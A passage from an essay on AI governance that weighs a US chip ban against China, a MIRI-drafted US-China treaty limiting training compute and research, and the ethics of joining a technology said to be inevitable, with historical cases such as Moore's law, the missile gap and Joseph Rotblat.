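That is the time China would need to reach the present frontier, and going beyond it would probably be slower. In Tadepalli's model of research, a developer with a ninth of the American computing power progresses about 37 percent as fast. Take some ability that American companies would have reached in one more year. China would need six months to catch up and then

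1 / 0.37 ≈ 2.7 years

to make the same further progress. It would have the ability after about 3.2 years instead of one, so the American ban would have delayed it by a little over two years. The calculation assumes that China gets no more chips and no help from abroad. If American researchers moved to Chinese companies, or if the Chinese government saw a chance to take the lead and spent far more, the delay would be shorter. It could be longer if the Chinese companies had been relying on American models to copy.

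American companies might also move. Model weights are files that can be copied, and researchers can take their expertise abroad, as Samuel Slater did when he brought his knowledge of cotton mills from England to America. A data centre is much harder to move, and a new one needs chips, power and usually more than a year of building work. But large AI data centres are already under construction in the Gulf states with American partners, so a company leaving the United States might not have to start from nothing. The sponsors of the American bill want export controls and agreements with allies partly to prevent such moves. Export controls could deny a company that left new American chips, but chips already abroad would be hard to recover.

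Those existing chips would make any ban slow to take effect. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold chips equal to about 690,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of March 2026. If one developer could use them all together, at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about four days. The chips are scattered among many owners, who also use them to serve customers, but a government that wanted to continue could still get several years of training out of the chips it already had. A Dutch ban on new sales of ASML's most advanced machines would also be slow to take effect, because chipmakers would keep the machines they had bought.

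#### Reaching Chinese companies from Washington

American officials can also restrict the chips that Chinese developers rent. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Earlier controls focused on where the chips were, so Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips without importing them.

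The rule could slow some Chinese companies considerably. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot would still be releasing models, however, and it could keep some access through licences or smuggling.

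The rule may also push Chinese developers toward Huawei's chips, since they have more reason to make those work when Nvidia's are harder to rent. Washington loses influence over each company that switches. That is a bad result if the United States later wants to stop Chinese AI altogether, but it may be acceptable to officials who mainly want to stay ahead for the next few years. Amodei supports strict controls for that reason, and Mowshowitz lists three chip bills he backs.

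China has even less power to halt AI alone. If every Chinese company stopped tomorrow, the American ones would still be ahead and still have customers. A Chinese halt could slow them only indirectly, by removing the fear of losing to an authoritarian state, so it would be a good test of how much that fear matters. Amodei's other reasons for continuing, the benefits of AI and the belief that people can build it safely, would remain.

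### A treaty

A treaty between the United States and China could close routes to AI that would stay open if either country acted alone. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, have drafted such a treaty. The two countries would lead a coalition through an executive council, to which they could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues think the two could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join the coalition.

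AI needs both computing and knowledge, but more of one can make up for less of the other, so the draft restricts both.

#### Limits on training and chips

The draft forbids any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and could do smaller ones freely. DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The coalition could change the limit later.

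To enforce the limits, members would first have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would trace past sales, require owners to report what they have, look for unusual electricity use and follow up tips from whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to follow because few companies make them. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

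At 40 percent efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 operations in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. Someone with a legal number of unmonitored chips could therefore train a small model secretly, but could hardly exceed the upper limit.

Inspectors at monitored sites would have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one, which the draft permits. At first they would need constant physical access. The authors hope that tamper-resistant devices in the chips could later do some of this checking, so that fewer inspections are needed.

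#### Limits on research

The most controversial part of the draft restricts research on better ways to train general AI, and on anything that would help people evade the inspectors. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but the limits on computing would not last without these restrictions. They use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that rate, a legal run of 10^24 operations would match today's runs of 10^26 after about 4.2 years. At the sixfold rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it would take 2.6 years.

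The coalition could keep lowering its limits to compensate, but it would soon have to monitor ordinary people. If the limit of 16 chips fell threefold each year, it would be below one chip within three years. A sudden improvement could be worse, because the coalition might have no time to react. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. A completely different method might need few chips from the start.

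Inspectors would enforce the research limits by interviewing scientists, protecting whistleblowers and checking that approved training runs used only known methods. The paper argues that this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars could continue.

#### Enforcement and stages

Under the draft, members would first restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines to countries that stay outside the agreement. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then escalate to disrupting the project by unspecified means. The wording appears to allow sabotage or military force. That threat might deter a small state, but it would be far less credible against the United States or China, since both have nuclear weapons. The agreement would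 depend on each of them still believing that the other's restraint was worth more than a lead in AI.

Scher and colleagues propose starting with openness and measures to build confidence, then adding restrictions as support grows, because they don't expect governments to accept all this at once. The full halt might then last decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years and governments had dealt with other dangers such as misuse and mass unemployment.

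They argue against a smaller treaty because each missing part would leave a way to get around the rest. They think another country would catch up within a couple of years if the United States and China alone stopped, with no enforcement elsewhere. A register of new chips would miss the ones that companies already own. A voluntary declaration wouldn't reassure either government, since each would suspect the other of hiding chips. And if governments waited until a dangerous model existed, they would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

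The last of these arguments may already count against the draft. The draft leaves people free to run existing models, which made sense if those models could not do much AI research. Lifland and colleagues report that by November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Inspectors can interview a few thousand scientists, but they would find it much harder to learn what thousands of copies of a model were working on. A treaty signed now would probably need stricter monitoring of existing models than the 2025 draft provides for.

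### Objections to the treaty

#### Nobody wants to sign it

Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. They argue that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. They may be right if the danger is as large as they think, but leaders would also have to agree that it is. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent and still opposes a halt.

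The two governments have moved a little closer since then. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI in July 2025, but it was meant to spread the technology and coordinate rules, not to stop development. According to Parekh, neither Washington nor Beijing took up the companies' call for a slower pace in September. A hotline might be a reasonable first stage of the MIRI plan, but countries often set up hotlines with rivals while intending to keep competing with them.

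Lifland proposes that the United States pause its AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Pausing first would avoid a deadlock like the one over Baruch's plan for the atomic bomb, in which each side wanted the other to take the first risk. It would also use up part of the American lead, so it would be hard to repeat if the negotiation failed. The AI Futures Project wants a deal that would hold off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

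#### Inspectors could not detect cheating

In some respects AI chips are easier to monitor than uranium, because they come from a few factories and large numbers of them use a great deal of electricity. How hard it would be to catch a cheat depends on the size of the secret project. To finish a run in three months at 40 percent efficiency, a developer would need roughly:

- 320 H100s for 10^24 operations, using less than half a megawatt with cooling;
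- 32,000 H100s for 10^26 operations, using about 45 megawatts.

A large office building could hide the smaller project, and Cottier and Bye's satellite method wouldn't detect 320 chips in a basement. The larger project would be much harder to hide. The low limit therefore gives the coalition a margin for error, because a cheat could go slightly over it unnoticed but would probably have to go far over it to train a model better than today's best. This margin lasts only as long as algorithms don't improve much.

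That makes the halt depend mostly on the research limits, which are the hardest part to verify. As with biological weapons, much of the forbidden work would look like permitted work, and researchers can develop a good idea without a factory. Nuclear inspectors missed most of Iraq's programme when they could visit only declared sites. The authors propose relying on national spying as well as inspectors, and they accept that inspections might expose military or commercial secrets.

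A member could also withdraw and, because the draft lets countries keep their data centres, begin a huge training run within days. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments destroyed the chips and the chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other countries far more time to respond. They left this measure out because it would also end the use of existing AI and make it even harder to win support for the treaty.

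#### It would concentrate power

The draft would put most of the world's AI chips in monitored buildings and give governments a reason to keep track of scientists. A government could use both against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence might have more power than any government has now. They think between one and ten people could be in control.

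The reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is coming fairly soon and somebody would be able to control it. If it is a long way off, the treaty would create new surveillance powers to prevent something that wasn't about to happen. The proposed safeguards are narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries. But the executive council would begin with only two countries, so most of the world would have no share in that control at first. Other states might come to resent this, as many non-nuclear states resent the nuclear ones.

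#### People would lose the benefits

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is even partly right, a halt of several decades would mean that a great many people die of diseases AI could have cured. Scher and colleagues answer that people could keep using today's models and keep developing specialised ones, including for medicine. That would preserve some of the benefits, but probably not the fastest progress, which Amodei expects from general systems that can do research themselves.

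How long a halt must last matters more here than anywhere else. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could continue for decades, because nobody can tell in advance how long alignment will take, and governments could end a long halt early more easily than extend a short one about to expire.

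## How to act when an outcome is said to be inevitable

Amodei calls a full stop to AI infeasible, and few officials in Washington or Beijing seem to disagree. They may be right, but if everyone who could help stop a technology believes that nobody can, none of them will try, and the technology will arrive as they expected. So someone who hears that an outcome is inevitable should ask whether that belief is helping to cause it. Even if the outcome would occur anyway, an engineer, an investor or a minister still has to decide whether to take part.

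### Beliefs that come true because people hold them

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) imagines a rumour that ruins a sound bank in 1932. Some depositors hear that the bank can't pay its debts and rush to withdraw their money. Others see the queue and join it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so this one fails. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He also gave the example of two governments that believe war between them is inevitable. Each arms itself against the other's "defensive" moves, and the weapons help to bring on the war. Afterwards, people who predicted the war cite it as proof that they were right from the beginning.

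It is often hard to tell whether a belief was false to begin with. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) offers a more practical test. He asks whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. He also requires that at least some of those involved misunderstand what is happening. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they understand this, so Biggs does not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

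Real bank runs often fail his test. Biggs reports that economic historians who studied the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's story, found that the banks that failed had been weaker beforehand than the ones that survived. Runs made some sound banks suspend withdrawals for a time, but there is little evidence that runs often ruined sound banks. So a belief that seems to have made itself true may have been true already.

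### Moore's law as a target

In 1965 the chemist Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to a doubling every two years. Ten years of growth multiplies the number by about 1,000 at the first rate and by 32 at the second. Mollick (2006) calculates that the density of memory chips then doubled about every 26 months, which multiplies it by about 25 in a decade. He argues that Moore's law looks so accurate because it is really several predictions, each replacing the last when the industry changed.

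The early success was not self-fulfilling. Moore told Mollick that in 1975 "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it", though companies later did. Intel could make smaller components only if other companies developed the materials and machines in time, and according to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his associates promoted the law partly for that reason. They also set up industry roadmaps, which listed what engineers would have to achieve by which year. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan dates the American roadmap to 1992 and its expansion into an international one to 1998. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) reports that hundreds of scientists and engineers worked on the American version.

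It would be foolish for a machine maker to spend a fortune on equipment that no chip company was ready to use, or for a chip company to design chips that no machine could make. A shared forecast let both invest at the same time. Bits&Chips quotes Moore agreeing that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". By Biggs's definition, it is closer to a convention such as driving on the left, because the engineers who met the targets knew that they were targets.

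Belief in the forecast also had limits. Components became harder and more expensive to shrink, Intel lost its dominance in the mid-2010s, and the international roadmap ended in 2016. The forecast helped the industry keep a steady pace while the next step was physically possible and somebody would pay for it, but it could not create those conditions.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans believed it was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 of them within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960, and as president he sped up the American programmes. By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the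 Soviet Union was actually behind the United States, with no more than about 25 long-range missiles ready to launch, and probably far fewer.

The United States went on to deploy more than 1,000 long-range land-based missiles. The Soviet Union then built the huge missile force that some Americans had warned of in 1958, and by about 1970 it had more of these missiles than the United States.

This resembles Merton's example of the two governments, but it is only partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. The Soviet lead predicted for the early 1960s never appeared. The later Soviet build-up also had other causes, including the Soviet retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Soviet leaders would probably have wanted to match American forces anyway. Washington kept building after it learned the truth, so the false belief was not the only cause of the American programme. If Americans had known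 the real numbers in 1958, both countries would probably still have built hundreds of missiles, but perhaps more slowly.

Biggs's reasons why people act on false beliefs fit the episode well. Waiting for better evidence seemed far more dangerous than building missiles that might prove unnecessary. Kennedy, the US Air Force and missile manufacturers, among others, also stood to gain from the belief.

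### Inevitability in the US Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how people talked about AI at six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She recorded whom each witness represented and grouped statements from 15 hours of testimony into themes. She found three ideas that industry witnesses often put forward and senators accepted: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in accordance with American values.

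Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said of the pause that some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush. Two of the three witnesses at that hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the open letter asking for a pause. William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because researchers had published the algorithms and anyone could send software across the world.

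Blumenthal treated a pause as something to forecast, although few people were better placed to propose one. His forecast was correct, since no leading company paused. But Leach goes too far when she says that he was unwilling to consider limiting the companies' power. That September, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to have a licence.

Leach's evidence shows that the argument was common at the hearings, but not how much it influenced anyone. She gives representative quotations and does not count how often each theme came up. Booker used the image of the genie four months before Dally did, so their quotations can't show a senator repeating what industry had told him. Her numbers are also inconsistent. She writes that ten of sixteen participants came from industry, but she lists 21 witnesses and classes eight of them purely as industry. She also infers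 from the options Sam Altman discussed that he believes in inevitability, but concedes that he never said so.

She also accuses the industry of contradicting itself by saying that AI is unstoppable but that regulation would make it stagnate. Both claims can be true if the industry means that AI will be developed somewhere, and that strict American rules would drive development to other countries. A senator could have asked the witnesses whether they meant this, because the answer affects what a law could do.

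### Self-serving and still true

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the belief that transformative AI is inevitable to writers such as the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that the prize for creating superhuman machines was so great that people would stop at nothing to be first. Fisher and Severini reply that anyone confident that transformative AI is coming has to assume that machines can be truly intelligent, that patterns in the distant past are a guide to the future and that progress will remain exponential. They think nobody can prove these assumptions scientifically. If such AI does become inevitable, they write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believe it is.

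AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote, so doubts about whether machines can do demanding intellectual work are now much harder to defend. Their point about competition doesn't depend on those doubts. They don't trace any particular decision to the belief in inevitability, but the founding of OpenAI is a good example. It followed Altman's message to Musk that AI was almost certainly unstoppable.

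An industry witness can reply that a self-serving belief may still be true. Dally's employer sells the chips that AI companies need, which is a reason to check what he said, but researchers really had published the algorithms. He left out that a developer also needs advanced chips, which few companies can supply.

When a technology is said to be inevitable, one thing to check is whether any developer would build it whatever the others did. Suppose that five companies could build a dangerous technology. Each would prefer that nobody did, but will build it if it expects any of the others to. All five will build it if they expect the others to, and none will if they all expect restraint. Either belief comes true, so the technology's arrival would not prove that it had been inevitable. But if one of the five would build it regardless, the other four will follow once they know this, and changing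 what the companies believe about one another cannot prevent the technology from being built.

The most useful thing to find out is therefore whether any capable developer would continue if all the others stopped. At least one leading AI company probably would, if only for the profits, so AI development is unlikely to be continuing only because people believe it will. That belief does affect the pace, though, because much of the hurry comes from fear of rivals.

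A company that calls a technology unstoppable but spends heavily on lobbying against a pause presumably thinks a pause could happen. But it may fear only that the pause would bind it and not its foreign rivals, so its lobbying is better evidence that a government could stop the company than that anyone could stop the technology.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Suppose the belief is true, and someone else will probably do the work if one person refuses. *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 1975) examines this excuse for doing the work oneself. Most people are reluctant to accept it from, say, a scientist who develops chemical weapons, but Glover thought that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to rebut.

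Glover distinguished it from the excuse that one person's share of the harm is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's meal. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single baked bean from every plate of 100 beans, and nobody notices the loss of one. The villagers go just as hungry, yet every bandit can say he did no noticeable harm to anyone. Glover answered with a "principle of divisibility", under which each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each of the 100 villagers, which adds up to one whole lunch. He did not apply it where nothing happens below a threshold, as with one extra vote in a landslide.

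The principle works for dangers that add up, such as the risk of a leak from each of 20 laboratories. It doesn't help when someone else will do the same harm if the first person refuses. If another bandit is waiting outside to eat whatever the first one leaves, the villagers will go hungry even if the first bandit takes nothing.

Derek Parfit tackled a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people, X and Y, shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither makes him worse off, given what the other does, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Here that group is X and Y, because they could have prevented the death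 without anyone else's help.

It is less clear what this implies for someone with a replacement waiting, because the smallest group that could have prevented the harm then includes the replacement, who hasn't done anything yet.

In *What We Together Do*, a draft he marked as very rough, Parfit (1988) withdrew the proposal as a guide to action. He still thought it might make sense to say that we acted wrongly together although each of us acted rightly. But he argued that because only individuals make decisions, each person should choose the act with the best expected result, given the evidence about what others will do. In his example, a flood has trapped ten miners, who are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, and closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever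 they are. The rescuer should close the third, because closing either of the others would save only five on average, even though one of them would in fact save all ten.

Considering expected results also resolves most real versions of the two-gunmen case. X can rarely be certain that Y will fire and hit. If there is a 90 percent chance that Y kills the man, X's shot raises the man's risk of death from 90 to 100 percent, which is reason enough not to shoot. Parfit's later view is the better guide for a person deciding alone. Sets of acts still matter to people who can decide together, such as members of a profession who could all agree to refuse.

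### Calculating whether to take part

A company asks an engineer to design a plant that will make a dangerous chemical. An accident would kill 1,000 people. If she designs the plant, the chance of an accident is 1 percent, so the expected number of deaths is 10. If she refuses,

- there is an 80 percent chance that the company finds a replacement, and otherwise it drops the plan;
- the replacement is less careful, so the chance of an accident is 1.2 percent, or 12 expected deaths;
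- the plant opens a year later, which gives the town time to prepare for an accident and prevents 2 of those deaths.

The expected number of deaths if she refuses is

0.8 × (12 − 2) = 8.

Refusing saves two lives on average, even though someone else will probably build the plant and build it less safely. In general, taking part reduces the expected harm only if

*h* < *p* × (*r* − *d*),

where *h* is the expected harm if she does the work, *p* is the chance that someone replaces her, *r* is the expected harm if the replacement does it and *d* is the harm that the delay prevents. The table changes these numbers.

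| Situation | Deaths if she takes part | Deaths if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | 8 |
| A replacement is certain | 10 | 10 |
| A replacement is certain and just as careful | 10 | 8 |
| The delay prevents no deaths | 10 | 9.6 |
| The replacement's accident risk is 2 percent | 10 | 14.4 |

The engineer therefore can't decide whether to take part from the chance of a replacement alone. Even when a replacement is certain, refusing does no worse than taking part, unless the replacement would be much more dangerous. If the replacement's accident risk is 2 percent, the engineer should take part whenever the company's chance of finding one is above 56 percent.

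If someone just as careful is certain to replace a person who refuses, "only the timing changes", but refusing still saves two lives. So even if the Mechanize essay is right that people can only hasten automation or wait for it, hastening it is a choice with consequences. Timing can also be a reason to take part. If a disease kills 1,000 people a day, a scientist who brings forward its cure by three months saves about 90,000 lives, even if someone else would have found it later.

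Benefits can reverse the answer in the engineer's case too. Suppose the chemical is a medicine that would save 30 lives. If she takes part, the plant saves 20 lives on balance. If she refuses, there is only an 80 percent chance of having the medicine, so the plant is expected to save 0.8 × 30 − 8 = 16 lives, and fewer once we count the patients who die during the year's delay.

This arithmetic is easy to abuse, because the person doing it often wants the job. If five candidates each believe they are twice as careful as any of the others, at most one can be right, but all five will conclude that they ought to accept. The formula also assumes that a newcomer takes somebody's place. A founder who starts another company to build AI more safely adds a competitor, which may make the others hurry.

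Refusing can also affect the chance that someone else takes the job. Suppose the 80 percent comes from ten engineers, each with a 15 percent chance of accepting. If the first engineer's refusal persuades five of them to turn the job down, the chance that the company finds anyone falls to 56 percent, and the expected deaths fall to 5.6. Glover had such effects in mind when he wrote, in a line Stafforini quotes, that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He also saw that people would use the idea that one act makes no difference to rationalise terrible behaviour. One solution, according to the lecture notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021*, is to keep the idea secret from most people, but that seems hopeless because people already know the excuse.

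Some philosophers reject this kind of calculation. In 1973, Bernard Williams described a chemist who could take a job in weapons research and do it slowly, knowing that a more enthusiastic man would get it if he refused. Williams thought a theory was flawed if it simply required the chemist to accept, because it ignored what he stood for. A person may reasonably refuse such a job on principle, but should not then claim to have made the world safer.

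### Joseph Rotblat

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. "My fear was that someone would put the idea into practice," he later wrote, as quoted in The Independent. That November, after moving to Liverpool, he raised the subject with the physicist James Chadwick because he feared a German bomb. Their experiments became part of the basis for the MAUD report, according to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*.

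Rotblat told the National Security Archive that he thought the Allies needed a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. He had good reason to join, given what he knew in 1939, because the other builder would be Nazi Germany and very few people in Britain were working on the problem. He was wrong about how far Germany would get, but he could not have known that.

*Rotblat Account* explains that Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos in late 1944, once it was evident that the Germans had abandoned their project and his reason for building the bomb had gone. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. By then it was almost perfectly true that someone else would do the work if he didn't. The laboratory had thousands of other people and tested a bomb less than seven months later, and there is no sign that his absence delayed it. His decision to join early probably did much more to bring the bomb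 about than his departure could do to prevent it.

His departure mattered mainly for what he did instead. He spent the rest of his academic career on medical uses of physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the nuclear danger. He wrote 40 years later that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar project arose.

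Rotblat's departure might have influenced others at the time if they had known the reason for it. But the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues most often said they stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some agreed with him that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers.
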